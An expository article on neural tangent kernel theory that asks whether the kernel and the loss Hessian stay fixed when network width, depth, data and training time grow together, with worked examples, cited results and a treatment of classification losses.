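# The neural tangent kernel and the fixed-Hessian assumption when width, depth and data grow together

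## Networks, kernels and limits: the background

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs to a neural network that measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes the network's output at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that it stops changing during training once the network's layers are wide enough. A network with an unchanging kernel trains like a linear model. The curvature of its squared loss, which limits how large a training step can safely be, also stays constant, so a single early measurement can be used for the rest of training. This may not hold for real networks, which are deep as well as wide and train for a long time on a lot of data.

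### A network and its training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it. In a fully connected network the units sit in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before it and adds a constant, its bias. Every unit except the output then passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as tanh or the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. Let $L$ be the depth (the number of layers of weights), $m$ the width (the number of units in each hidden layer) and $d$ the number of entries in an input $x$. For a network with a single output,

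$$h^{(0)}=x,\qquad z^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m_{\ell-1}}}\,W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell)},\qquad h^{(\ell)}=\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad f_\theta(x)=z^{(L)},$$

where $m_0=d$ and every later $m_\ell$ equals $m$. The vector $\theta$ collects all the weights and biases, which start as independent random draws. Adding up $m$ random terms gives something of size about $\sqrt m$, and the factor in front cancels that growth.

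The number of parameters is $p=(d+1)m+(L-2)(m+1)m+(m+1)$. With $d=784$ inputs, width $m=1{,}000$ and depth $L=5$, this is about 3.8 million. Doubling the width raises it to 13.6 million, while doubling the depth instead raises it to 8.8 million.

Training uses $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a target $y_i$. The error on example $i$ is $r_i=f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$, and the squared loss is $\mathcal L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$. Some authors divide this loss by $n$. For a fixed dataset, the division only rescales the learning rate, but it matters when $n$ grows, because duplicating every example doubles the sum and its curvature while leaving the average unchanged.

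Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Gradient flow is the idealised version with very small steps. Shrink $\eta$ and take correspondingly more steps, so that the product $t=\eta\times(\text{steps})$ stays the same, and the path of the parameters approaches the solution of

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta).$$

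A thousand gradient descent steps at $\eta=0.01$ correspond to a time $t=10$ in gradient flow. Gradient flow is easier to analyse than gradient descent, but it does not capture the problems caused by steps that are too long.

### How the outputs move

The parameters of a large network are hard to interpret one by one, so it helps to ask what training does to the outputs. The derivation, which Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, give in full, needs only the chain rule. At any input $x$, whether or not it belongs to the training set,

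$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

The loss depends on the parameters only through the $n$ training outputs, so $\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta_j=\sum_i r_i\,\partial f(x_i)/\partial\theta_j$. Substituting this and swapping the two sums gives the function-space equation:

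$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\,r_i,\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs. Each output moves by a sum of the errors on all the training examples, weighted by the kernel. If the output at $x_i$ is too high by 2 and $\Theta(x,x_i)=3$, that example pushes the output at $x$ down at a rate of 6 per unit of time. If the two gradients are at right angles, the example has no effect on the output at $x$. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes the kernel as a measure of how similarly the outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in the parameters.

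With finite step sizes, the equation holds to first order in $\eta$. The next term, of order $\eta^2$, contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. These derivatives also appear in the kernel's time derivative, so they control how fast the kernel changes.

A kernel is a symmetric function of two inputs that equals an inner product $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$ for some list of features $\varphi$. It is usually interpreted as a measure of similarity. The simplest kernel is $x\cdot x'$, where the features are the entries of the input. For the tangent kernel, the feature list is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, which has $p$ entries.

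Stack the gradients at the $n$ training inputs as the rows of an $n\times p$ matrix $J$. The kernel values on the training set then form the $n\times n$ matrix $K=JJ^\top$, and the vector of errors obeys

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-Kr,\qquad \frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=-r^\top K r.$$

A matrix of the form $JJ^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, so under gradient flow the loss never rises. If every eigenvalue is positive, the loss keeps falling as long as any error remains. The eigenvalues can all be positive only if there are at least as many parameters as examples, since the rank of $K$ cannot exceed the number of parameters $p$.

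*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) contrasts two views of the same process. In parameter space, the loss is a complicated function and distance is Euclidean. In function space, the loss is a simple quadratic, $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$, and the complication is in the kernel, which acts as a changing measure of distance. The equation above therefore does not make the problem easier yet, because $K$ depends on $\theta$, which changes during training.

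### Models whose kernel cannot change

For one class of models $K$ does not depend on $\theta$. Jacot and colleagues begin with a model that adds up fixed functions $g_1,\dots,g_p$ with adjustable coefficients:

$$f_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\theta_j\,g_j(x).$$

The derivative with respect to $\theta_j$ is $g_j(x)/\sqrt p$, which contains no parameters. The tangent kernel is therefore $\frac1p\sum_j g_j(x)g_j(x')$ throughout training. The functions $g_j$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear in $x$. For example, a cubic polynomial is linear in its four coefficients even though its graph is curved.

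When $K$ is constant, $dr/dt=-Kr$ has an explicit solution, in which the component of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, the first component falls to about 37% of its starting size by $t=0.05$, and the second by $t=1$.

A network is different because its parameters multiply each other. Bahri and colleagues use a very small case, a two-layer network with one input number and no nonlinearity, $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i v_iu_i\,x$. As a function of $x$ this is a straight line through the origin, about as simple as a model gets. Its tangent kernel is nevertheless

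$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}{m}\,x\,x',$$

which changes whenever training changes the lengths of $u$ and $v$. (It changes little if $m$ is large, which is the effect that the theorem of Jacot and colleagues makes general.)

### Curvature and the largest stable step

The Hessian of a function of $p$ variables is the $p\times p$ matrix of its second derivatives. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along the corresponding eigenvector, meaning how quickly the slope changes in that direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) call the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian the sharpness in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*.

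The link between sharpness and learning rate already appears with one parameter. Take the loss $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$, whose minimum is at zero and whose curvature is $a$. One step of gradient descent gives

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta a\theta=(1-\eta a)\,\theta,$$

so every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta a$. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for positive $\eta$ and $a$ means $\eta<2/a$.

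Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a curvature of 20, for which the limit is 0.1. At $\eta=0.09$ the factor is $-0.8$, so a parameter starting at 1 goes to $-0.8$, then $0.64$, then $-0.51$. It overshoots the minimum each time but gets closer, and after 20 steps it is within about 0.012. At $\eta=0.11$ the factor is $-1.2$, and the parameter goes from 1 to $-1.2$, $1.44$, $-1.73$ and, after 20 steps, about 38.

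On a quadratic with many parameters, each eigenvector direction evolves separately by this rule, so the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. Cohen and colleagues include a second direction in the same example, with curvature 1. At $\eta=0.09$ its factor is 0.91, and 15% of the initial error remains after 20 steps. On its own, that direction would be stable at a learning rate of nearly 2.

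Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the stability threshold. Cohen and colleagues show that classical momentum with a carry-over of 0.9 raises the largest stable sharpness from $2/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) still takes $2/\text{sharpness}$ as the base case and adds a correction that depends on the optimiser.

For a model linear in its parameters, the squared loss is exactly quadratic and its Hessian is $J^\top J$. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel $K=JJ^\top$, so the largest eigenvalue of $K$ determines both the fastest rate of learning and the largest stable step. Both matrices stay constant during training, so measuring this eigenvalue once beforehand is enough to choose a safe learning rate for the whole run.

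The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, but a quadratic approximates it near any given point, with the Hessian at that point as its matrix. The $2/\text{sharpness}$ rule applies to that approximation. If the sharpness is 20 at the start of training, the limit is 0.1, and a learning rate of $\eta=0.09$ is below it. If the sharpness later rises to 25, the limit drops to 0.08 and the same rate is too large. The fixed-Hessian assumption is that curvature measured at one point of training remains valid for the rest of training, or for a stated part of it.

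### Why the order of limits matters

An infinite-width theorem describes what networks approach as the width $m$ grows. Every real network has finite width and depth, and how well the theorem describes it depends on how the two compare. The limit of the depth-to-width ratio $L/m$ depends on how depth and width grow. If depth is fixed at 10 and width increases from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, the ratio falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, and its limit is zero. The limit is zero for every fixed depth, so sending depth to infinity afterwards changes nothing. If width is fixed at 100 and depth goes to infinity first, the ratio goes to infinity, and increasing the width afterwards does not make it finite. If depth and width grow together with $L=m/2$, the ratio stays at one half.

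Real properties of networks also behave this way. Bahri and colleagues work out an example for deep networks with random weights and no nonlinearity. For a given input, the value of a first-layer unit follows a Gaussian distribution across random initialisations, so its fourth moment is three times its squared variance. Each further layer multiplies the ratio of the fourth moment to this Gaussian value by $1+2/m$, so after $L$ further layers the ratio is $(1+2/m)^L$.

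| Width $m$ | Further layers $L$ | $L/m$ | Fourth moment relative to a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.24 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 7.39 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | about 400 million |

The limit is exactly 1, the value for a Gaussian, if width goes to infinity first, and infinite if depth does. With $L=cm$ it is $e^{2c}$, which can be any number above 1. The first and third networks in the table have the same very large width, but the infinite-width answer is very accurate for one and off by a factor of seven for the other. Each layer contributes an error of about $1/m$, so $L$ layers contribute about $L/m$.

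Two limits commute if the order in which they are taken makes no difference. Hayou (2023), in *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes a weak version of this property from a strong one. The weak version requires only that width-then-depth and depth-then-width give the same result, which covers networks much wider than deep or much deeper than wide. The strong version requires the same result however the two grow, including at comparable rates. The distinction matters in practice because most calculations send width to infinity first, which is easier. Their results carry over to any network that is both wide and deep if the limits commute in the strong sense, but otherwise may be wrong for a network whose depth is a sizeable fraction of its width.

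The width and depth limits do not commute for the tangent kernel of a plain fully connected network. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, note that when width goes to infinity first, the kernel at initialisation converges to a single value that does not depend on the random draw of the weights, whereas Hanin and Nica proved that for ReLU networks it stays random when depth and width grow in proportion. Hayou and Yang showed that the limits do commute for basic statistics at initialisation in residual networks, where each layer adds a suitably scaled correction to its input. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, extended this to the outputs of residual networks without nonlinearities after a fixed number of training steps.

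In the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, only the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, while depth, the number of examples and the length of training stay fixed. People who build larger networks usually increase all four. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) note in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* that the classical results leave open whether the kernel stays fixed when width and depth grow together. A larger $n$ also enlarges the matrix $K$, and a longer run gives small changes in the kernel more time to add up. The question is how fast depth, data and training time can grow relative to width before curvature measured at the start of training stops being a usable guide to the rest of training.

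## The tangent kernel theorem and its conditions

At finite width, the tangent kernel of a fully connected network is random at initialisation because the initial weights are random. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to the same limit $\Theta_\infty$ for every initialisation. This limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that, at infinite width, the kernel stays at $\Theta_\infty$ over any fixed length of training time.

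Neither result implies the other. A linear model built from $p$ randomly chosen functions has a kernel that never changes during training, but that kernel depends on which functions were chosen. Some infinitely wide networks start with the same kernel for every initialisation, but their kernel then changes during training. The initialisation result lets someone choosing a learning rate calculate the curvature without building the network, and the training result means that the calculated value stays correct.

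### Computing the limiting kernel

The limit is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. Take ReLU units without biases, and let

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_i\,\sigma\big(z_i(x)\big),\qquad z_i(x)=\frac{u_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d},$$

where all the weights start as independent standard Gaussian draws. The factor 2 makes up for the ReLU, which on average sets half of its inputs to zero. Differentiating with respect to every weight and adding up the products, as Bahri and colleagues do for a general nonlinearity, gives

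$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma(z_i(x))\,\sigma(z_i(x'))+\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}\cdot\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_i^2\,\sigma'(z_i(x))\,\sigma'(z_i(x')).$$

The first sum comes from the output weights $v_i$ and the second from the hidden weights $u_i$. Both are averages over $m$ independent units, so by the law of large numbers they approach their expected values as $m$ grows, with a random error of about $1/\sqrt m$.

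For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues repeat the argument one layer at a time. The result is a recursion, which starts from $\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x')=\Theta^{(1)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'/d$. With the factor 2 in every later layer, each step is

$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=2\,\mathbb E[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)],\qquad \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=2\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)],$$

$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)}=\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}+\Theta^{(\ell)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}.$$

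Here $u$ and $v$ are the values of one unit in layer $\ell$ at inputs $x$ and $x'$. They are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ gives their variances and covariance. The kernel of a network with $L$ layers of weights is $\Theta_\infty=\Theta^{(L)}$. In each step, $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is the contribution of the newest layer's weights, and $\Theta^{(\ell)}\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is the contribution of all the earlier weights, which affect the output only through active units.

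For the ReLU, the expectations have closed forms, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, take from earlier work on kernels. If $u$ and $v$ each have variance 1 and their covariance is $\cos\varphi$, then

$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=\frac{\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi},\qquad \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=1-\frac{\varphi}{\pi}.$$

Consider two inputs of length $\sqrt d$ at an angle of 60°. Their starting covariance is $\cos 60°=0.5$.

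| Layers of weights | $\varphi$ | $\Sigma(x,x')$ | $\dot\Sigma(x,x')$ | $\Theta(x,x')$ | $\Theta(x,x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.500 | – | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.609 | 0.667 | 0.942 | 2 |
| 3 | 52.5° | 0.684 | 0.708 | 1.351 | 3 |

The last row is a network with two hidden layers, where $0.684+0.942\times0.708=1.351$. For an input paired with itself, $\varphi$ is zero and both $\Sigma$ and $\dot\Sigma$ equal 1, so every layer adds exactly 1. The kernel matrix for these two inputs is therefore

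$$K=\begin{pmatrix}3&1.351\\1.351&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Jacot and colleagues checked both results on ReLU networks with four layers of weights, using ten initialisations at each of two widths, 500 and 10,000. The average kernel was almost the same at both widths, but individual kernels varied less between initialisations in the wider networks. After 200 steps at a learning rate of 1.0, the kernels of the narrower networks had visibly grown, while those of the wider networks had hardly changed.

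### Solving the training equation

With $K$ constant, the error along each eigenvector decays exponentially, as noted earlier. If $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the eigenvectors, of length 1, and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ the eigenvalues, the whole error vector is

$$r(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{-\lambda_k t}\,\big(q_k\cdot r(0)\big)\,q_k.$$

The matrix above has eigenvalue 4.351 along $(1,1)$ and 1.649 along $(1,-1)$. The network therefore learns what the two targets have in common faster than it learns how they differ. Suppose that the targets are 3 and 1 and that both outputs start at zero. The initial error is $(-3,-1)$, which splits into a common part $-2\,(1,1)$ and a difference part $-1\,(1,-1)$. The outputs are then

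$$f(x_1)=3-2e^{-4.351t}-e^{-1.649t},\qquad f(x_2)=1-2e^{-4.351t}+e^{-1.649t}.$$

At $t=0.5$ the outputs are 2.33 and 1.21. The second has overshot its target because training on the first example is still pushing it up. By $t=2$ the outputs are 2.96 and 1.04.

On real data the eigenvalues can be much further apart. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and obtained 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, for a loss averaged over the examples. The first eigenvector was nearly constant across the images, so a network in this regime would remove an error shared by all the images about 42 times faster than an error along the second eigenvector. They suggest this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow directions are often the noisy ones.

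Jacot and colleagues also tested the predicted path by choosing a target that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenvector. An infinitely wide network would move towards this target in a straight line. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones deviated less from that line. The narrower ones converged faster, which they think may be because the kernels of these networks grew during training, since doubling the kernel has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

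If every eigenvalue is positive, the errors go to zero and the prediction at any other input $x$ converges to

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^\top K^{-1}(y-f_0),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values $\Theta_\infty(x,x_i)$, $y$ lists the targets and $f_0$ the initial outputs on the training set. With zero initial outputs this is kernel regression, a much older method that predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values and chooses the weights to fit the training data. In the example the weights are $K^{-1}y=(1.066,-0.147)$. An input of the same length halfway between the two, at 30° from each, has a kernel value of 2.244 with both, so the trained network predicts $(1.066-0.147)\times2.244\approx2.06$.

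A network's initial output is usually random and nonzero, which leaves a random term in the prediction that vanishes at the training inputs but not elsewhere. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to remove this term by building two identical copies of a network and using the difference of their outputs. This difference is zero at the start, but its gradient is not, so it can still learn.

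The formula requires $K$ to be invertible. If the same input appears twice with different targets, $K$ has an eigenvalue of zero, and training cannot remove the error along that eigenvector. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for distinct inputs of equal length, all eigenvalues of the limiting kernel are positive if the network has at least one hidden layer and its nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

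### From outputs to parameters

Jacot and colleagues described the outputs of a network under gradient flow. Lee and colleagues extended the result to the parameters and to steps of finite size. They compared the network with its linearisation at the initial parameters $\theta_0$,

$$f^{\text{lin}}_\theta(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

and trained both from the same starting point. For squared loss, they proved that the gap between the two outputs is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$ at every time $t\ge0$, with probability close to 1. The change in the kernel matrix obeys the same bound.

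The total distance the parameters move stays bounded as the width $m$ grows. There are about $m^2$ hidden weights, so very small changes to each are together enough to fit the data. In three-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images, Lee and colleagues measured a relative change of about $1/m$ in the weights between hidden layers. The relative change was about $1/\sqrt m$ in the input and output layers, which have far fewer weights.

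The theorem holds for learning rates below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix. In the two-example case, this bound is $2/6=0.33$, somewhat stricter than the stability limit $2/\lambda_{\max}=0.46$.

The linearised model matched real training closely when the networks were wide. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The linear model predicted how the loss, individual outputs and individual weights changed during training. It also matched the training of a convolutional residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, which used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, momentum and batches of eight. Conditions favoured the linear model, because Lee and colleagues kept learning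 rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation.

The kernel measured in a network at the start of training gave better predictions than the infinite-width kernel $\Theta_\infty$. The measured kernel's random deviation from $\Theta_\infty$ was of order $1/\sqrt m$, while training moved it by only about $1/m$, less than the theorem allows. If both constants of proportionality were 1, the kernel of a network of width 2,048 would start about 2% away from $\Theta_\infty$ and then move by about 0.05%. Measuring the curvature of a finite-width network is therefore better than calculating it from the recursion.

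### What the theorem assumes

Jacot and colleagues simplify their proof by sending the layer widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the first hidden layer, but all the layers of a real network are finite at once. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, proved that the kernel at initialisation has a limit when all the widths grow together, and extended this to other standard architectures. Lee and colleagues also let the widths grow together, and their result covers training. The training theorem of Jacot and colleagues requires a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, and that of Lee and colleagues requires one whose slope has no jumps, so neither strictly covers the ReLU, although both groups used it in experiments. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a sufficiently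 wide, fully trained ReLU network makes the same predictions as kernel regression.

| Condition | Original theorem | Later proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Fixed | Still fixed |
| Number of examples | Fixed | Still fixed |
| Training time | Fixed | Lee and colleagues: unlimited, for squared loss |
| Step size | Gradient flow | Lee and colleagues: finite, below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$ |
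| Growth of the widths | One layer after another | Yang: together, at initialisation; Lee and colleagues: together, in training |
| Nonlinearity | Bounded second derivative | Arora and colleagues: ReLU |
| Scaling of the weights | $1/\sqrt m$ in front of each sum | Lee and colleagues: standard parameterisation, with a learning rate proportional to $1/m$ |
| Output layer | Linear | Still linear |

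Depth and data matter most for the fixed-Hessian assumption. Lee and colleagues bound the gap by $C/\sqrt m$, where $C$ does not depend on the width but may depend on the depth and the training set. If both are fixed, the value of $C$ does not affect the limit. If depth grows with width, the growth of $C$ determines how fast width must grow for the bound to vanish. A $C$ proportional to $\sqrt L$ would make the bound proportional to $\sqrt{L/m}$, so width would only have to grow faster than depth. If $C$ doubled with every layer, each extra layer would require four times the width to keep the bound the same. The theorem is compatible with both cases. It also does not establish how $C$ grows with the training set size $n$, although Lee and colleagues observed larger gaps as they increased the training set from 32 to 4,096 examples.

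The condition on training time in Jacot and colleagues' theorem requires the size of the error signal that drives the parameters, added up over training, to stay bounded as the width grows. For squared loss the errors shrink exponentially, so the total is finite even if training never stops, which is why Lee and colleagues could drop the time limit for that loss. In the two-example case, the total is at most the initial error divided by 1.649.

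Most people leave out the $1/\sqrt m$ factor and instead draw the initial weights with variance proportional to $1/m$. This standard parameterisation gives the same initial function but larger gradients. Lee and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds in this case if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. At width 100, a learning rate of 1.0 with the factor corresponds to about 0.01 without it. Scalings that let the hidden layers change more lead to different limits, in which the kernel changes during training.

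The last condition, a linear output layer, is necessary for the kernel to stay constant. Liu, Zhu and Belkin showed in 2020 that adding a nonlinear function after the last layer makes the kernel change during training, even at large width. This complicates applying the theorem to classifiers, which normally use such a function to turn their outputs into probabilities.

### Classification

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes and a single output $f$, let $s=1$ for one class and $s=-1$ for the other. The loss on one example is then $\ln(1+e^{-sf})$. It shrinks as $sf$ grows but never reaches zero, so training would not stop at any finite output. If the network can classify every training example correctly, training can always reduce the loss further by making the outputs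 larger in magnitude.

The case of one example and a constant kernel value $\Theta(x,x)=3$ can be worked out by hand. The correct-class output $g=sf$ obeys

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\frac{3}{1+e^{g}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{g}+g=1+3t$$

if it starts at zero. It reaches 1.07 at $t=1$, 5.69 at $t=100$ and 10.31 at $t=10{,}000$. The growth is only logarithmic, but it has no limit, and neither does the total error signal. Over any fixed time the signal is bounded, because the error on an example is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The original theorem therefore covers cross-entropy for a fixed training time, but the extension to unlimited time fails.

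Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the kernel itself then moves. They studied fully connected and residual ReLU networks under gradient flow. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the training set. At any finite width and for any initialisation, there is a pair of inputs for which the largest gap over time satisfies

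$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big|\Theta_t(x,x')-\Theta_\infty(x,x')\big|\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a wide enough network's kernel stayed close to the limit forever. Its smallest eigenvalue would then stay above some positive number, which would force every training output to infinity. Outputs can only become infinite if some parameters do. In these networks, infinite parameters make the kernel unbounded too, which contradicts the assumption.

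The bound is small. With $\lambda_0=1.65$, it is 0.21 for two examples and less than one in a million for 1,000 examples. But it does not shrink as the width grows, so the limits of infinite width and infinite time do not commute. The kernel is constant over any fixed training time if width goes to infinity first, but the deviation does not disappear at any width if time goes to infinity first.

The kernel moved much more in the experiments of Yu and colleagues than the bound requires. They trained a four-layer network of width 500 for 100,000 passes through the data to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and the kernel values they tracked kept growing. Whether the kernel goes to infinity, and at what rate, is an open question. Lee and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the problem. With cross-entropy loss, their linearised model tracked wide networks well at first, but if the two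 already differed before the outputs began to grow steadily, the gap later became much larger. The gap appeared later in wider networks.

In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) found two ways to restore the theorem for unlimited training time. Both treat the softmax, which converts outputs to probabilities, as part of the loss, so the network keeps a linear output layer. In both cases, they proved that the network's outputs stay within about $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ of the linearised network's throughout training, where $c$ depends on the architecture.

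One way is to add a penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from the initial parameters. Any $\beta>0$ works if the network is wide enough, even with ordinary labels that give the correct class a probability of 1. The penalty grows as the outputs do, so training has a finite end point. In the one-example case with $\beta=0.01$, the output settles at about 4.24, which gives the correct class a probability of 98.6%.

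This differs from weight decay, the usual penalty in practice, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Plenk and colleagues point to a 2020 result by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that, under gradient flow with weight decay, an infinitely wide network eventually outputs zero for every input. Its kernel cannot have stayed constant. So beyond a fixed training time, the theorem does not cover a classifier trained in the ordinary way, with or without weight decay.

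The other way needs no penalty but requires targets that give every class a positive probability. Label smoothing, a common technique, does this by replacing a target of 1 with about 0.95 and sharing the rest among the other classes. With two classes, the best output is then $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ instead of infinity. With a standard softmax, the result applies to differences between the outputs, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

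The guarantee for label smoothing may need an extremely wide network. The required width grows as a constant that depends on the loss shrinks, and the proof bounds that constant below by a multiple of $e^{-K_0/p_{\min}}$, where $K_0$ is a bound on the initial loss and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest target probability. With $K_0=0.69$ and $p_{\min}=0.05$, the exponential is about one in a million. Since $K_0$ bounds the sum of the losses over all examples, more data makes the exponential smaller.

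Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even MNIST experiment to compare the options. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. Label smoothing stopped the divergence, but the kernel settled noticeably far from its starting value. With a penalty of $\beta=0.01$, the kernel stayed almost constant, even though the network was not especially wide.

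## What it means for the Hessian to stay fixed

A constant tangent kernel determines how a network's outputs change, but a safe learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss. The kernel and the curvature are closely linked for squared loss and less so for cross-entropy. People also use "the Hessian" for two different matrices, so saying that it stays fixed can mean several things.

The model Hessian at an input $x$ is $\nabla^2 f(x)$, the $p\times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the network's output. It does not depend on the targets or the loss, whereas the loss Hessian, $\nabla^2\mathcal L$, depends on all the training examples and their targets. If a model is linear in its parameters, its model Hessian is zero, but its loss Hessian usually is not. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) explains the constant kernel through the model Hessian, but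 most work on learning rates concerns the loss Hessian.

### Splitting the loss Hessian

Write the loss as $\mathcal L=\sum_i\ell_i(f(x_i))$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output. The chain rule gives the gradient $\sum_i\ell_i'\,\nabla f(x_i)$. Both factors in each term depend on the parameters, so differentiating again produces two sums:

$$\nabla^2\mathcal L=\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i''\,\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top}_{G}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i'\,\nabla^2 f(x_i)}_{R}.$$

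The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ contains only first derivatives of the network, so replacing the network with its linearisation leaves only $G$. The residual term $R$ contains the model Hessians. For squared loss, $\ell_i''=1$ and $\ell_i'$ is the error $r_i$, so $G=J^\top J$ and $R=\sum_i r_i\nabla^2 f(x_i)$.

For squared loss, $G$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix $K=JJ^\top$ in any network at any point in training, not only in linear models. If $Kq=\lambda q$ with $\lambda\neq0$, multiplying both sides by $J^\top$ gives

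$$J^\top J\,(J^\top q)=\lambda\,(J^\top q),$$

so $J^\top q$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works in reverse. In the earlier two-example case, $G$ therefore has eigenvalues 4.351 and 1.649 and is zero in the other $p-2$ directions. Averaging the loss over the examples instead of summing it divides the eigenvalues of $G$ by $n$, here to 2.176 and 0.825.

The sharpness differs from the largest eigenvalue of $G$ by at most the absolute value of $R$'s largest eigenvalue in magnitude. $R$ is small if either the errors or the model Hessians are small. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit bound for a two-layer linear network with $d$ inputs and one training example for each. In the scaling used so far, the gap is at most $\|r\|/\sqrt{md}$. With ten inputs, width 1,000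 and an error vector of length 3, that is 0.03.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) leaves out $R$ because $G$ has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so a quadratic built from $G$ alone cannot fall to minus infinity in any direction.

### Four claims about a fixed Hessian

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Near-linearity | The model Hessian is close to zero everywhere training goes |
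| Constant curvature | The loss Hessian keeps its initial value for the whole run |
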